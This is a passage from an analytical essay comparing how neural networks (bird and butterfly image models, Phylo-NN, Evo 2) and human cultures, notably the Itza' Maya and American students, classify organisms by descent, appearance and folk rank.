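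K was 0.415 for the 198 birds in the phylogeny, which make up less than 2% of the species in the collection. When Sun randomly shuffled the species around the tree 999 times, the highest K was 0.363. The network's representations therefore contain some information about descent, but relatives resemble each other much less than they would under random drift. One likely reason is convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits.

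Sun then looked for directions in the representations along which relatives were most alike. The strongest direction had a K of 2.08, against a maximum of 1.33 in the shuffled data. Sun concludes that the network separated inherited similarities from convergent ones. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because Sun used the phylogeny to choose the directions. The strongest direction also accounted for about 32% of the variation in the birds' main lifestyle, such as living in the air or on the ground, so it did not cleanly separate ancestry from way of life.

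### Butterflies that copy each other

Mimicry is a harder test because natural selection has made distant relatives look alike. The butterflies *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* don't interbreed, but in many places their local subspecies have nearly the same wing pattern. Both taste bad, and a shared pattern helps predators learn to avoid them. *Deep learning on butterfly phenotypes tests evolution's oldest mathematical model* (Hoyal Cuthill, Guttenberg and colleagues, 2019) describes a network trained on photographs of 1,234 of these butterflies from 38 subspecies.

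At each training step, the network received two images of one subspecies and one of another, and it learned to place the matching pair closer together. It identified the subspecies in 86% of test images, compared with about 5% for guessing. A tree built from the distances between subspecies grouped mimics from different species together instead of separating *erato* from *melpomene*. On average, mimics from the two species were closer to each other than subspecies of the same species.

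Within each species, the network's tree resembled trees built from genes far more than random trees did, although it would fail a test based only on whether it separated the two species. The match was closer for genes linked to wing colour than for genes with no known role in it. In *erato*, the network's trees were even more similar to the colour-gene trees than the colour-gene trees were to those from the other genes. Different parts of the genome can have different histories, so anyone who uses a phylogeny as the standard still has to choose which genes to build it from.

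### Fish with two answer keys

The bird and butterfly networks received no evolutionary tree in training. *Discovering Novel Biological Traits From Images Using Phylogeny-Guided Neural Networks* (Elhamod, Uyeda and colleagues, 2023) introduces a model, Phylo-NN, that did. It turns a photograph of a fish into a sequence of codes, and it is trained so that successive parts of the sequence identify the fish's ancestors at successive levels of the tree. The data covered 38 species of teleosts, the group that contains most living fish. Teleosts are a clade, so the problem with the word "fish" doesn't arise here.

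Elhamod and colleagues scored the same representations against two sets of distances between species, one based on branch lengths in the phylogeny and the other on eight body measurements made by experts. They also tested three methods that did not use the phylogeny. Concept whitening gives each species its own direction in the representation, latent space factorisation separates information about species from everything else, and VQGAN is an ordinary image generator. The table gives the Spearman correlations at the species level.

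| Method | Body measurements | Phylogeny |
|---|---|---|
| Phylo-NN | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Concept whitening | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Latent space factorisation | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| VQGAN | 0.31 | 0.24 |

Phylo-NN and concept whitening tie when judged by body measurements, but Phylo-NN is ahead by 0.11 when judged by the phylogeny. A researcher who used only the measurements would see no benefit at the species level from teaching the model about evolution. Using only the phylogeny would mean scoring Phylo-NN on something close to its training target.

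The two standards are also not fully independent. Elhamod and colleagues rotated the body measurements towards the directions in which related fish were most alike, and used rates of evolution to calculate the distances. When a species' measurements were missing, they sometimes substituted those of its closest relative. A standard based on appearance alone might have disagreed more with the phylogeny.

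A better test of what Phylo-NN learned used three species that the researchers left out of training. The distance between two species' codes is 0 when the codes are identical. Each new species was between 0.43 and 0.48 from a known member of its own genus, and between 0.62 and 0.73 from the other two fish in the comparison. The model had not been taught where the three species belonged, so it must have used their appearance. But fish of the same genus usually look alike, and three species are too few to show what the model would do with one whose appearance is misleading.

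### The tree of life in a DNA model

A model that receives DNA instead of photographs can't be misled by the similar wings of swifts and swallows. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe such a model in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. They trained it on genomes from across the living world to predict DNA one letter at a time. Goodfire, an interpretability company that worked on the project, later searched the model's representations for evolutionary relationships. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, published in May 2026, states that "the entire tree of life lies on a complex manifold" (a curved surface) inside a genomic model.

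*(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026), an independent attempt to reproduce the result, gives details of the test. Goodfire used more than 2,400 species of bacteria, so the test covered one large part of the tree of life. For each species, the reproduction ran stretches of DNA covering about 5% of the genome through Evo 2 and averaged the representations from one of its middle layers. This gave one point per species, which could be compared with a published phylogeny of bacteria.

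If the points lie on a curved surface, a straight line between two of them may leave the surface, as a tunnel from London to Sydney would. Goodfire therefore linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route along the links. On a semicircle of radius 1, for example, the straight line between the ends has length 2, while the distance along the curve is about 3.14. Three equal hops between points on the curve add up to 3, which is much closer to the distance along it.

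Goodfire also trained a linear map from the representations to a smaller space in which angles would match phylogenetic distances as closely as possible. The reproduction reports these correlations with phylogenetic distance:

| Distance measured in the model | Goodfire | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance (Spearman) | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| Along the curved surface (Pearson) | 0.78 | 0.379 |
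| In the trained space (Pearson) | 0.98 | 0.504 |

The reproduction found the same general pattern, but it was much weaker. The work was limited to four and a half days and one graphics processor, and its species came from just three portions of Evo 2's training data, which may have covered the tree unevenly. These limits could explain part of the gap. But the 0.504 figure comes from the same species used to train the reproduction's map, while Goodfire tested its map on held-out branches. That difference should have favoured the reproduction. Without Goodfire's exact list of species, it is hard to tell which figures are more typical.

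Evo 2 also had help from its training data, part of which, according to the reproduction, contained tags giving each organism's place in the taxonomy. The model's page on PyPI, a software repository, gives instructions for prompting it with species tags. The reproduction left the tags out of the DNA it tested because they would have revealed the answer. But Evo 2 was still trained on genomes with taxonomic labels, whereas Sun's bird network was never given labels for families or orders.

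### Ancestry or letter counts?

The match has a simpler explanation. When two lineages separate, their DNA accumulates different mutations, so the number of differences tends to grow with time. A program that only counted mismatched letters would produce distances that tracked the phylogeny, without representing ancestors or branches. Averaging over many parts of a genome makes a letter-by-letter comparison impossible, but it preserves overall statistics such as GC content (the share of letters that are G or C) and the counts of short sequences. Closely related bacteria often have similar values for both, so a model that recorded only these statistics could still place relatives near each other.

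*The Geometric Alignment Tax* (Raju, 2026) provides indirect evidence that Evo 2 relies heavily on such statistics. The sequence on one strand of DNA determines the sequence on the other. Raju used representational similarity analysis to compare Evo 2's representations of DNA sequences with those of their opposite strands. The correlation was 0.88 for DNA from a human chromosome but only 0.14 for random DNA, so the model had not learned a general rule connecting the strands. Raju then shuffled the human sequences, keeping each one's counts of neighbouring letter pairs but not its order. The shuffled sequences recovered 97% of the difference in correlation between random and real DNA. Raju concludes that Evo 2's representations work like tallies of short sequences. This makes the simpler explanation more plausible but doesn't test it, because the experiment compared strands rather than species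 and the only real DNA it used was human.

Matching distances is also easier than recovering the branching order. Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models*, built trees from models' representations of proteins and compared them with published trees. They used a score that is 0 when two trees share all their branches and 1 when they share none. On both collections of trees, Evo 2 scored 0.84, worse than the 0.75 they got by counting mismatches between sequences. A standard method that first aligns the sequences scored 0.65 on one collection and 0.32 on the other. Several protein models beat the mismatch count on one collection, but none did on the other.

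This shows that representations from the same model can be a poor guide to the branching order. It doesn't refute Goodfire's result, because individual proteins contain much less information than whole genomes, and Evo 2 is a DNA model. To test the simpler explanation directly, researchers could measure how well GC content and short-sequence counts match the phylogeny for the same bacteria used in the Evo 2 analysis.

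### Right about descent, wrong like people

Even if Evo 2 had recovered the bacterial tree perfectly, that would be little evidence of whether its concepts resemble human ones. Most people have no everyday categories for families of bacteria, and biologists worked out much of that tree by comparing molecules. A model that correctly grouped more familiar organisms by descent would put crocodiles with sparrows and lungfish with humans, whereas many people would put crocodiles with lizards and lungfish with salmon.

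A model could also become more like ordinary people while becoming less accurate about evolution. The bird network loses points against a phylogeny for placing buttonquails among the quails, but English speakers named buttonquails for their resemblance to quails. This example doesn't establish that the network groups birds as people do, because Sun didn't ask anyone to sort them. The network's cluster of extinct birds is a reason for caution, since people would probably not treat "known from skeletons and drawings" as a kind of bird.

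Most comparisons can't distinguish a model that groups species by descent from one that groups them by appearance, because close relatives usually look alike. The informative cases are species whose appearance is a poor guide to their ancestry, such as tinamous, swifts and mimetic butterflies, and an average over thousands of species can hide them. For these cases, researchers need to know how people who live alongside the animals classify them.

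## What do folk taxonomies have in common, and how close are they to science?

Anthropologists have recorded plant and animal names in many communities that hunt, farm or gather. The folk taxonomies of these communities have much the same structure. At the level of "duck" or "oak", they also closely match biologists' groupings of species, though the match is weaker for broader groups. The reason for the match matters when judging models, because if any good learner would find the same groups, a model that finds them need not think much like a person.

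### Five ranks

In 1973 Brent Berlin, Dennis Breedlove and Peter Raven proposed general principles of folk classification, based partly on their work with the Tzeltal, a Maya people of southern Mexico. Berlin developed these principles further in a 1992 book. Atran (1998), in *Folk biology and the anthropology of science*, treats Berlin's names for the ranks as standard. The examples below from the Itza' Maya, who live in the rainforest of northern Guatemala, come from Atran, Estin and colleagues (1997), in *Generic Species and Basic Levels*.

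| Rank | Itza' Maya | Itza' Maya | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folk kingdom | animal | animal | plant |
| Life form | "walking animal" (mammal) | *ch'iich'*, birds and bats | tree |
| Folk generic | *ku'uk*, squirrel | *ch'om*, vulture | oak |
| Folk specific | *chäk ku'uk*, red squirrel | *b'ox ch'om*, black vulture | white oak |
| Folk varietal | *chäk ku'uk uchupal*, female red squirrel | *b'ox ch'om chäk upol*, red-headed black vulture | swamp white oak |

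The folk generic rank, which Atran calls the generic species, is central to folk taxonomies. It has far more categories than any other rank, and people in small-scale societies usually learn and name these categories most readily. A folk generic often corresponds to a scientific species or genus. Locally, species and genus often coincide, because a genus may have only one species in the area. Some folk generics are broader, such as "vulture", which covers part of a scientific family, and "bat", which covers an order.

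A folk category's name often indicates its rank. Folk generics tend to have simple names, folk specifics add a word, and varietals add another, though "tabby" is a one-word name for a kind of cat. The added word isn't always literal. The Itza' distinguish red mahogany from white mahogany, but the red kind is no redder. According to Atran, they prefer red mahogany for its deeper grain, and they probably call it red because Lowland Maya associate red with the east wind, which brings rain.

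The ranks don't always form a neat tree. People place some culturally important plants and animals in no life form, as the Maya do with maize and the Karam of New Guinea do with the cassowary, a large flightless bird. People also recognise groups between the folk generic and the life form, often without naming them.

### Ranks without fixed contents

Atran's central claim is that "ranks are universal, but the taxa they contain are not". On this view, every community has something like a life-form rank, but not every community has the category "bird". *Perceptual Similarity and the Relationship Between Folk and Scientific Bird Classification* (Wilson and Kemp, 2024) gives an example from Anindilyakwa, the language of Groote Eylandt in northern Australia. Anindilyakwa has no word for birds in general and includes them in *wurrajija*, a category that also contains bats and most kinds of insect.

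Atran distinguishes rank from hierarchy. Termites, pigs and lemon trees share a rank, he argues, because people expect each to be a separate kind with its own underlying nature. People also organise manufactured things into hierarchies, in which a chair is a kind of furniture and a car is a kind of vehicle, but those hierarchies don't put "chair" and "car" at the same rank.

WordNet is a hierarchy but has no ranks, since none of its levels has a special status. Folk taxonomies generally have three to six ranks, and people treat one of them as special. A model could therefore closely reproduce the distances between concepts in WordNet and still miss this feature of human classification.

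The evidence does not fit neatly with the claim that ranks are universal. Hunn (1976), in *Toward a Perceptual Model of Folk Biological Classification*, objects that anthropologists need an "artful weighting" of linguistic, formal and biological considerations to decide which categories are generic. That makes it hard to test independently whether people name generics first. For example, the Tzeltal word *hihte'*, "oak", covers several kinds of oak with two-part names, as folk specifics should have, but also a live oak that people usually call by a single word, as they would a folk generic. Tzeltal speakers also recognise six particular kinds of *pehpen*, "butterfly or moth", and treat most of the rest as "just butterfly". This leftover group has no distinctive look of its own, much as "mutt" in English covers dogs of no particular breed.

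### Clusters and rules

Hunn's alternative starts from how similar organisms seem to people, and treats a folk generic as a cluster that stands out. Hunn proposes measuring this with a ratio that rises with the distance between the cluster and its nearest neighbour and falls with the distance between the cluster's two most dissimilar members. He defines the generic as the category with the highest ratio in a nested series.

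The simplest such ratio divides the gap by the spread. Suppose white oaks have a spread of 1 and lie 0.5 from the nearest other oak. Oaks as a whole have a spread of 2 and lie 4 from the nearest other tree, and trees have a spread of 12 and lie 3 from the nearest bush. The ratios are 0.5 for white oaks, 2 for oaks and 0.25 for trees, so "oak" is the generic because its ratio is highest. Hunn conceded that the proposal may assume too much, since it requires people to have "tape measures" in their heads. Distances between a model's representations can be measured, so researchers could compute this ratio at each level and check whether it is highest for people's folk generics.

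In Hunn's account, people define life forms such as "tree", "bush" and "vine" by a few features, mainly the stem and leaves, rather than by overall resemblance. Members of the same folk generic can therefore belong to different life forms. Many English speakers consider willows trees, but some willows are bushes. Similarly, a category of flying animals would include flying squirrels but not other squirrels, although they all look like squirrels.

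If Hunn is right, comparing distances suits some ranks better than others. A model might use the category "tree" reliably even though its representations of trees are widely scattered, because the category depends on only a few features of trees. A probe trained to pick out trees could detect the category even if it doesn't show up in a table of overall distances.

### Naming trees, reasoning about oaks

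Psychologists found that people in American cities and universities favour a different level. In 1976, Eleanor Rosch and colleagues looked for a "basic level" of categories, at which people can list many features that members share, handle members with similar movements, picture their average shape, and think of the category's name first. They expected "maple" and "trout" to be basic for their American students, but the tests pointed to "tree" and "fish", which are life forms. Very familiar animals such as dogs and chickens were exceptions.

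Lack of experience with nature probably explains much of this. Atran cites a study in which American students on a nature walk called 75% of the species they saw simply "tree". *Folkbiology Doesn't Come from Folkpsychology* (Atran, Medin and colleagues, 2001) reports that Highland Maya children on a similar walk tended to give folk generic names. *Evolution and Devolution of Knowledge* (Atran, Medin and Ross, 2002) describes a search of the *Oxford English Dictionary*'s quotations from the sixteenth to the twentieth centuries. After the nineteenth century, use of the word "tree" fell by 26%, while use of names such as "oak" fell by 50%.

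Besides naming, researchers can look for a favoured level using category-based induction, in which people infer that a property of one kind of thing also holds for related kinds. In a 1997 study, Atran, Estin and colleagues asked 12 Itza' Maya, aged 50 to 80, and 21 young adults raised in Michigan to make such inferences. In a typical question, participants learned that all black vultures could catch an invented disease and judged whether all other birds could catch it too. The researchers varied the rank of both categories, so some questions went from "black vulture" to "vulture" and others from "vulture" to "bird".

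Both groups became much less willing to generalise once the conclusion went above the folk generic. If the Americans favoured "bird" for inference as well as naming, their confidence should have stayed high up to "bird" and fallen only above that level. The researchers scored answers of "all", "few" and "none" as 3, 2 and 1, then calculated how much of the variation each possible dividing line explained.

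| Dividing line for the conclusion | Itza' Maya | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Between kingdom and life form | 2.2% | 6.6% |
| Between life form and folk generic | 37.2% | 19.5% |
| Between folk generic and folk specific | 1.4% | 0.2% |

The line just above the folk generic matters most in both groups, but its apparent strength depends on the scoring. When the researchers counted only whether people answered "all", the line explained 18.3% of the variation among the Itza' and 25.8% among the Michigan participants, which reversed the order of the two groups. The Michigan participants also gave some weight to life forms, especially "fish" and "bird". The Itza' drew their main line for fish at the life form, perhaps because they think water carries disease well.

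Atran and colleagues conclude that people everywhere expect biological properties to follow folk generics, even when they can't tell one generic from another. An American who can't distinguish a beech from an elm may still assume that each has its own diseases. The researchers argue that perceived similarity can't explain this, since the Americans in Rosch's tests found life forms, such as trees, easier to perceive than generics.

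The wording of the names could explain part of the result more simply. "White oak" contains the word "oak", but "oak" doesn't contain the word "tree". The Itza' names follow the same pattern, so participants could have used the wording to decide how far to generalise. One question for the American students relied on a misleading name, treating the meadowlark as a kind of lark. It isn't one, and the researchers doubted that the students knew this. They accept that language helps people find the right level but argue that it can't explain why people expect that level to carry so much biological information.

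The experiment can't separate these explanations well. It was also small, and the Itza' answered questions only about diseases, whereas the Americans also answered questions about proteins and enzymes. Still, it gives a good reason to test a model's inferences separately from its naming, because a model that labels most photographs "bird" might still generalise a new fact about one robin only to other robins. For a language model, the test should include pairs such as "tabby" and "cat", in which the narrower name doesn't contain the broader one.

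### How close is the match?

Atran, Medin and Ross measured the agreement between folk and scientific classification using studies of Maya groups, the Native American Menominee and other groups in the United States. Participants sorted local mammals, reptiles, birds, trees, palms or freshwater fish into piles, which the researchers used to build taxonomic trees. The correlation with evolutionary taxonomies averaged 0.75 at the folk-generic level and about 0.5 when higher levels were included.

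If people's own taxonomies correlate with an evolutionary one at about 0.5, a model whose taxonomy correlated with it at 1 would be closer to biologists' classification than to these people's. The correlation depends on the organisms and the method of comparison, so 0.5 is not a target for other experiments.

Some of the disagreement between folk and scientific taxonomies comes from appearances. The Itza' put swallows and swifts in one folk generic and count bats among the birds. They also group venomous coral snakes with vipers because both are dangerous.

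Folk categories occasionally capture a real distinction before scientists do. Wilson and Kemp mention the Iban of Borneo, who had long distinguished two kinds of *Artocarpus* tree that Western botanists treated as one until a 2022 genetic study.

Even a perfect match between folk and scientific taxonomies shows only that they group the same organisms together. Stringer (2024), in *Folkbiology in Endangered Languages*, notes that "foxglove", "witch's glove", "fairy fingers" and "dead men's bells" can all refer to the same plant but differ in sense. A comparison of category members would treat the four names as identical.

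### Scoring a category of birds

Wilson and Kemp compared folk bird names with two kinds of scientific classification. The folk names came from three unrelated languages: Anindilyakwa, Tlingit from south-east Alaska, and Zapotec from Oaxaca in Mexico. Anthropologists had documented the bird names in all three thoroughly with native speakers. For the traditional classification, Wilson and Kemp used the 1974 and 2023 editions of the Clements checklist of the world's birds. The 1974 edition relied mainly on visible traits and behaviour, while genetic research influenced the 2023 edition.

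They first used a score that Hunn devised in the 1970s. It is 0 when a folk category corresponds exactly to one heading in the checklist, such as a genus or family, and it rises as the category's members become more scattered. The Anindilyakwa category *yukwurrijija* shows how it works. It contains two species of kite, the little eagle and one of two local falcons. (Wilson and Kemp name the black falcon in one passage and the brown falcon in another, but the score is the same either way.)

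The first step is to find the broadest headings that contain only *yukwurrijija*. In the 1974 tree, one is the family that contains the kites and the eagle. The other is the falcon's species, because the other falcon in its genus has a different folk name. The next step is to find the lowest heading that covers all four birds, which in 1974 is an order. The family is one level below the order, and the species is three levels below it, with genus and family in between. The score is the larger of these two distances, 3.

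In the 2023 checklist, no order contains all four birds, so the falcon's route has to continue to the class, which contains all birds. This raises the score to 4.

Most categories did much better than *yukwurrijija*. Of the 77 Anindilyakwa categories, 55 (71%) matched the 1974 checklist exactly, as did 76 of 86 in Tlingit (88%) and 51 of 68 in Zapotec (75%). The 2023 figures were almost the same. These percentages probably overstate the match, because a category with only one species exactly matches any checklist that recognises that species. The Tlingit data had only 130 species for 86 categories, so at least roughly half the categories must have contained a single species.

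The average score, where lower is better, hardly changed between checklist editions. It went from 0.58 to 0.60 in Anindilyakwa, from 0.16 to 0.20 in Tlingit and from 0.41 to 0.40 in Zapotec. Only 15 categories across the three languages fitted one edition better than the other, and the confidence intervals overlapped heavily. This first analysis therefore found no statistically robust difference between the editions.

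### Which birds share a name?

Hunn's score can't be used with a phylogeny, which has no fixed ranks, or with a measure of how similar birds look. In their second analysis, Wilson and Kemp tested how well different measures of the distance between two species predicted whether they shared a folk name, using every pair of species. For each checklist, they counted the steps to a shared heading. For the phylogeny, they used the height at which the two lineages meet, averaged over 250 possible trees.

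They used measurements from AVONET, a bird database, as a stand-in for how similar birds look. The eleven traits included body mass and the dimensions of the beak, wings, legs and tail. They treated these traits as coordinates and measured the straight-line distance between species. The measurements leave out colour, which people notice, and no one asked speakers of the three languages how similar the birds looked to them.

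Wilson and Kemp compared the predictions with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

Here L is the probability that the fitted model gives to the observed names, n is the number of observations and k is the number of quantities estimated to fit the model. Better predictions lower the BIC, while extra complexity raises it. By a common convention, a difference of more than 10 is strong evidence for the model with the lower value.

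| Distances used to predict shared names | Anindilyakwa | Tlingit | Zapotec |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,427 | 986 | 2,853 |
| Phylogeny | 3,085 | 686 | 2,060 |
| Body measurements | 2,984 | 609 | 1,938 |
| 2023 checklist | 2,774 | 528 | 1,604 |
| 1974 checklist | 2,678 | 485 | 1,593 |
| 1974 checklist and body measurements | 2,396 | 439 | 1,478 |
| All except the 2023 checklist | 2,405 | 431 | 1,471 |

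The 1974 checklist was the best single predictor of folk names in all three languages, and the phylogeny was the worst. Eleven body measurements, which didn't include colour or song, fell in between. Adding them to the checklist improved the predictions in every language, lowering the BIC by 46 to 282. For example, the little eagle and the whistling kite share the name *yukwurrijija*. They are relatively far apart in the checklist but have similar measurements, so adding the measurements raised their predicted chance of sharing a name from 39% to 66%.

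Adding the phylogeny to these two predictors lowered the BIC by another 7 in both Tlingit and Zapotec. (Wilson and Kemp call the simpler model the best for Zapotec, but the full model has the lower BIC in their own figures.) In the full models, birds further apart in the phylogeny were slightly more likely to share a name once the other two distances were taken into account, so the better fit doesn't mean that speakers of those languages track descent.

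The second analysis found a difference between the checklists because it had far more data. The 190 Anindilyakwa species form 17,955 pairs, whereas Hunn's score gave one number for each of 77 categories. But the pairs aren't independent, because each bird appears in 189 of them, and moving one bird to a different order can change many distances at once. An ordinary regression treats every pair as separate evidence, so its results are probably less certain than they appear. This matters most for Zapotec, where the gap between the checklists was only 10.7 and the first analysis slightly favoured the 2023 edition. The gaps of 96 in Anindilyakwa and 43 in Tlingit are more convincing.

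A later preprint of *Perceptual Similarity and the Relationship Between Folk and Scientific Bird Classification* adds four languages (Innu, Saami, Tobelo and Tzeltal) and reaches the same conclusions.

### The world or the observer?

There are two main explanations for why folk and scientific categories agree. On the world-centred view, nature comes in distinct groups and careful observers discover them. On the human-centred view, Linnaeus and the speakers of Anindilyakwa agreed because they had the same kind of eyes and noticed the same features. Wilson and Kemp treat evolutionary descent as the best account of the world's objective structure. They argue that if folk names tracked that structure, the match between folk and scientific categories should have improved as biologists learned more about descent. The match seems to have got worse, which favours the human-centred view.

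The result counts against the idea that folk names mainly follow descent. It is weaker evidence on whether the names reflect the world or the observer, because the length of a bird's beak is as much a fact about the world as its ancestry. Someone who thinks the names reflect the world could reply that they follow real similarities in body and way of life. To answer this, researchers would need to show that people favour some real similarities over others because of how human perception works. Body measurements from a database can't show that without judgements from people.

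The two views may also apply at different levels. Barbara Malt suggested in 1995 that nature dominates where it comes in "discrete chunks", as it often does at middle levels of biological classification (quoted in *Folk classification*, ISKO Encyclopedia of Knowledge Organization). Higher up, where the divisions are less obvious, the person doing the classifying matters more. This fits both the drop in correlation from 0.75 to 0.5 and categories such as *wurrajija*.

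The explanations lead to different predictions about trained models. If distinct groups in nature are enough, the kind of data shouldn't matter much, and a network trained on photographs and another trained on DNA should both recover most folk generics. If human perception is essential, the photograph model should do better, particularly with birds whose looks are a poor guide to their ancestry. It should also do better the more its weighting of visible features resembles people's. Sun's bird network fits the second prediction in placing swifts with swallows, as the Itza' do, but not in clustering extinct birds together.

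Language models are a poor test of the two explanations because text contains the names people use. A model could learn folk categories from those names without observing the birds or having human-like perception.

Researchers could use Wilson and Kemp's regression to test an image model directly. They would add the model's distances between species as a predictor alongside the checklist and the body measurements, then see whether the regression predicts shared names better. An image model has access to colour, so it might well capture something that the measurements miss.

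On either view, a good image model should recover many folk generics, so success at that level is only modest evidence that it organises animals as people do. If a model grouped birds with bats and most insects, but apart from other animals, that would be much more specific evidence that it organises animals as Anindilyakwa speakers do, though the grouping would count as an error if judged by the English category "bird".

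## Where do cultures and experts sort the same organisms differently?

People have more choice about which similarities to use when they form groups broader than folk generics such as "oak", and Maya elders, American students, botanists and park workers choose differently. They also draw different conclusions from the groups they form. Some of the largest differences are between people who work with the same trees in the same city, so even one society may not have a single classification to compare a model with.

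### Mammals in Guatemala and Michigan

In a 1997 paper, Alejandro López, Scott Atran and colleagues compared how Itza' Maya elders and students from rural Michigan classify and reason about mammals. Atran writes that twelve people in each group sorted cards with the names of their own region's mammals into piles of those that "go together by nature". They merged their piles into larger ones until they saw no reason to continue, then returned to the first piles and split them. The researchers measured the distance between two animals by the stage at which they shared a pile. Most of the Itza' could barely read, but they used the cards as reminders and got much the same results as those who read well.

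The Itza' and the Michigan students were alike in their basic names for mammals. Atran (2002), in *Modular and cultural factors in biological understanding*, reports that 36 of 42 Itza' names (86%) and 30 of 40 Michigan names (75%) correspond to a scientific species. The two groups' classification trees also agreed substantially with each other and with a scientific classification, most closely at around the level of the family. The students' tree was no more accurate by scientific standards than the Itza' tree, despite the students' biology lessons.

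Both groups departed from science in some of the same ways. They put cats with dogs, although dogs are more closely related to weasels and raccoons. They also put the opossum with skunks and porcupines, although biologists place it apart from every other mammal in the two regions because it is a marsupial. Neither group, however, had another marsupial to compare it with.

The Itza' sorted partly by ecology, while the students sorted almost entirely by body form, especially size. The Itza' grouped monkeys with squirrels and tree-dwelling relatives of the raccoon, and set the otter apart because it lives in water. To check the group of tree-dwellers, the researchers asked which plants mattered most to the forest and which animals interacted with each plant. The same animals clustered together, so the group was probably not an accident of the card-sorting.

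Schooling had done little to change the students' tree, as their placement of bats shows. They had learned that bats are mammals but still put them beside rats, even though bats are no more closely related to rats than to cats. Atran suggests that science education mainly fixes the labels of categories.

### One answer key or several?

Combining twelve people's trees makes sense only if the trees are versions of one shared tree. López and colleagues tested this with cultural consensus analysis, which A. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder introduced in 1986. The method estimates how well each informant knows the community's answers from how much the informants agree with one another, so the researcher doesn't need an answer key.

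In the basic model, informant i knows the answer to any question with probability Di, called the informant's competence, and otherwise guesses among L options. The model assumes that there is one answer key, that informants answer independently, and that each informant's competence is the same for every question. Two informants both know an answer with probability DiDj, and then they agree. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they agree with probability 1/L. The expected share of matching answers is therefore:

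Mij = DiDj + (1 − DiDj)/L

Rearranging the formula removes the matches that come from guessing:

(L × Mij − 1)/(L − 1) = DiDj

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla answer 200 yes-or-no questions about which animals belong together. Ana and Ben agree on 172 of them, Ana and Carla on 145, and Ben and Carla on 140. Corrected for guessing between two options, these agreements are 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. Multiplying Ana's two figures and dividing by the third gives 0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40 = 0.81, which is the square of Ana's competence, because Ben's and Carla's competences cancel out. Ana's competence is therefore 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for Ben and 0.5 for Carla, so the researcher can give Ana's answers the most weight when reconstructing the answer key.

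For sorting tasks, researchers replace the corrected matches with correlations between people's distance tables. Medin and Atran explain in *The Native Mind* that the expected agreement between two people is still the product of their competences. With more than three informants, researchers can test whether one set of competences explains the agreement between every pair. The eigenvalues of the correlation table show how much of the variation each pattern explains. Researchers infer a consensus if the largest eigenvalue is much larger than the second (three times is a common rule of thumb) and accounts for most of the variation, and if everyone's score on the shared pattern is positive.

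In the invented cases below, four informants form two pairs. Correlations within each pair are always 0.6, but correlations between people from different pairs vary.

| Correlation across pairs | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The bottom case fails the test, so the researcher should not average the four people. The middle case passes, even though people agree more within their pair than across pairs, so a community can pass the test and still contain subgroups that differ consistently. To find such subgroups, Medin and Atran subtract the expected agreement from the actual agreement and look for a pattern in what is left. James Boster found such a pattern among the Aguaruna Jívaro of Peru. The Aguaruna shared a model for identifying manioc varieties, but members of the same kin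 or residential group agreed more than that model predicted.

Both groups in López and colleagues' study showed a strong consensus. But the Itza' taxonomy came from elders who still spoke the Itza' language, whereas a typical Itza' person now speaks mainly Spanish. Medin and Atran defend this choice because they wanted to contrast the traditions sharply, not to average across the population. A model that matched this taxonomy would therefore match the elders, but perhaps not younger Itza'.

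### Which disease will spread?

López and colleagues also asked whether the two groups reasoned alike from their trees. Both groups expected goats to share a disease with sheep more than with cows, because sheep are closer to goats in both trees. Where the trees differed, the inferences differed too. The students expected foxes to resemble dogs, while the Itza' expected them to resemble cats. The Itza' recognised that a fox has a dog's snout and paws, but they gave more weight to its size and hunting habits.

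The groups differed on questions about two pairs of animals. In one question, the students learned that wolves and deer have one disease and wolves and coyotes have another, then judged which disease all the other mammals on an island would have. Choosing the disease of the less similar pair, here wolves and deer, is called the diversity effect.

The similarity-coverage model, a standard model in psychology, explains the effect by how well each pair represents the whole category. It takes each category member's similarity to the animal in the pair that it resembles more, then averages the results. If the other mammals are a cow, a goat, a mouse and a squirrel, their similarities to a pair made up of a horse and a donkey might be 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, which average 0.5. Replacing the donkey with a gopher might change them to 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, which average about 0.78. The donkey adds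 little because it resembles the same animals the horse does.

The students chose the more diverse pair 96% of the time. *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought* (Coley, Medin and colleagues, 1996) reports that the Itza' did so only 35% of the time, significantly less than chance. A later account, *Knowledge and Category-Based Induction* (Coley, Shafto and colleagues), gives 38% and treats it as no systematic preference. Each person answered only four such questions.

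The Itza' understood the value of a varied sample. Asked how they would check several bags of corn before buying, they preferred to see one cob from each of two bags rather than two from the same bag. But with animals, they thought about how a disease would spread. One woman had to choose between a disease of rats and pocket mice and a disease of tapirs and squirrels. She chose the first because rats and mice keep close company, while tapirs and squirrels probably needed something like a biting bat to give them the same disease. Another participant also reasoned from ecology but reached the opposite conclusion, arguing that rats and pocket mice stay near the corn and don't go where other animals could catch their disease.

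This is a sensible way to reason about disease. Two very different animals may have the same illness because all mammals share a weakness to it or because an accident affected both, and the diverse pair would be better evidence only in the first case. The similarity-coverage model assumes that people know nothing relevant about the property, but the Itza' knew a good deal about disease.

Americans don't always prefer diversity either. Medin and Atran describe a study by Bailenson and colleagues in which American novices and American bird experts each chose the more diverse pair of birds on 58% of trials, and the Itza' did so on 45%. None of these figures differed reliably from chance or from one another. Undergraduates also abandon similarity when they have other relevant knowledge. They thought monkeys were more likely to share an enzyme with bananas than with mice, presumably because monkeys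 eat bananas. The 96% figure describes one group's answers about mammals, so it would be a poor standard for human reasoning in general.

### Three kinds of tree expert

The Itza' elders and the students differed in age, language, schooling and livelihood as well as knowledge. To narrow down the causes, the researchers studied tree experts in the Chicago area, who shared a language with the students and, like the Itza', had long experience of living things. The experts were taxonomists, landscapers and maintenance workers, all with at least ten years' experience.

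Coley and colleagues asked the experts which of two newly discovered diseases would attack more kinds of tree. For example, one disease affected white pine and weeping willow, and the other affected white birch and river birch.

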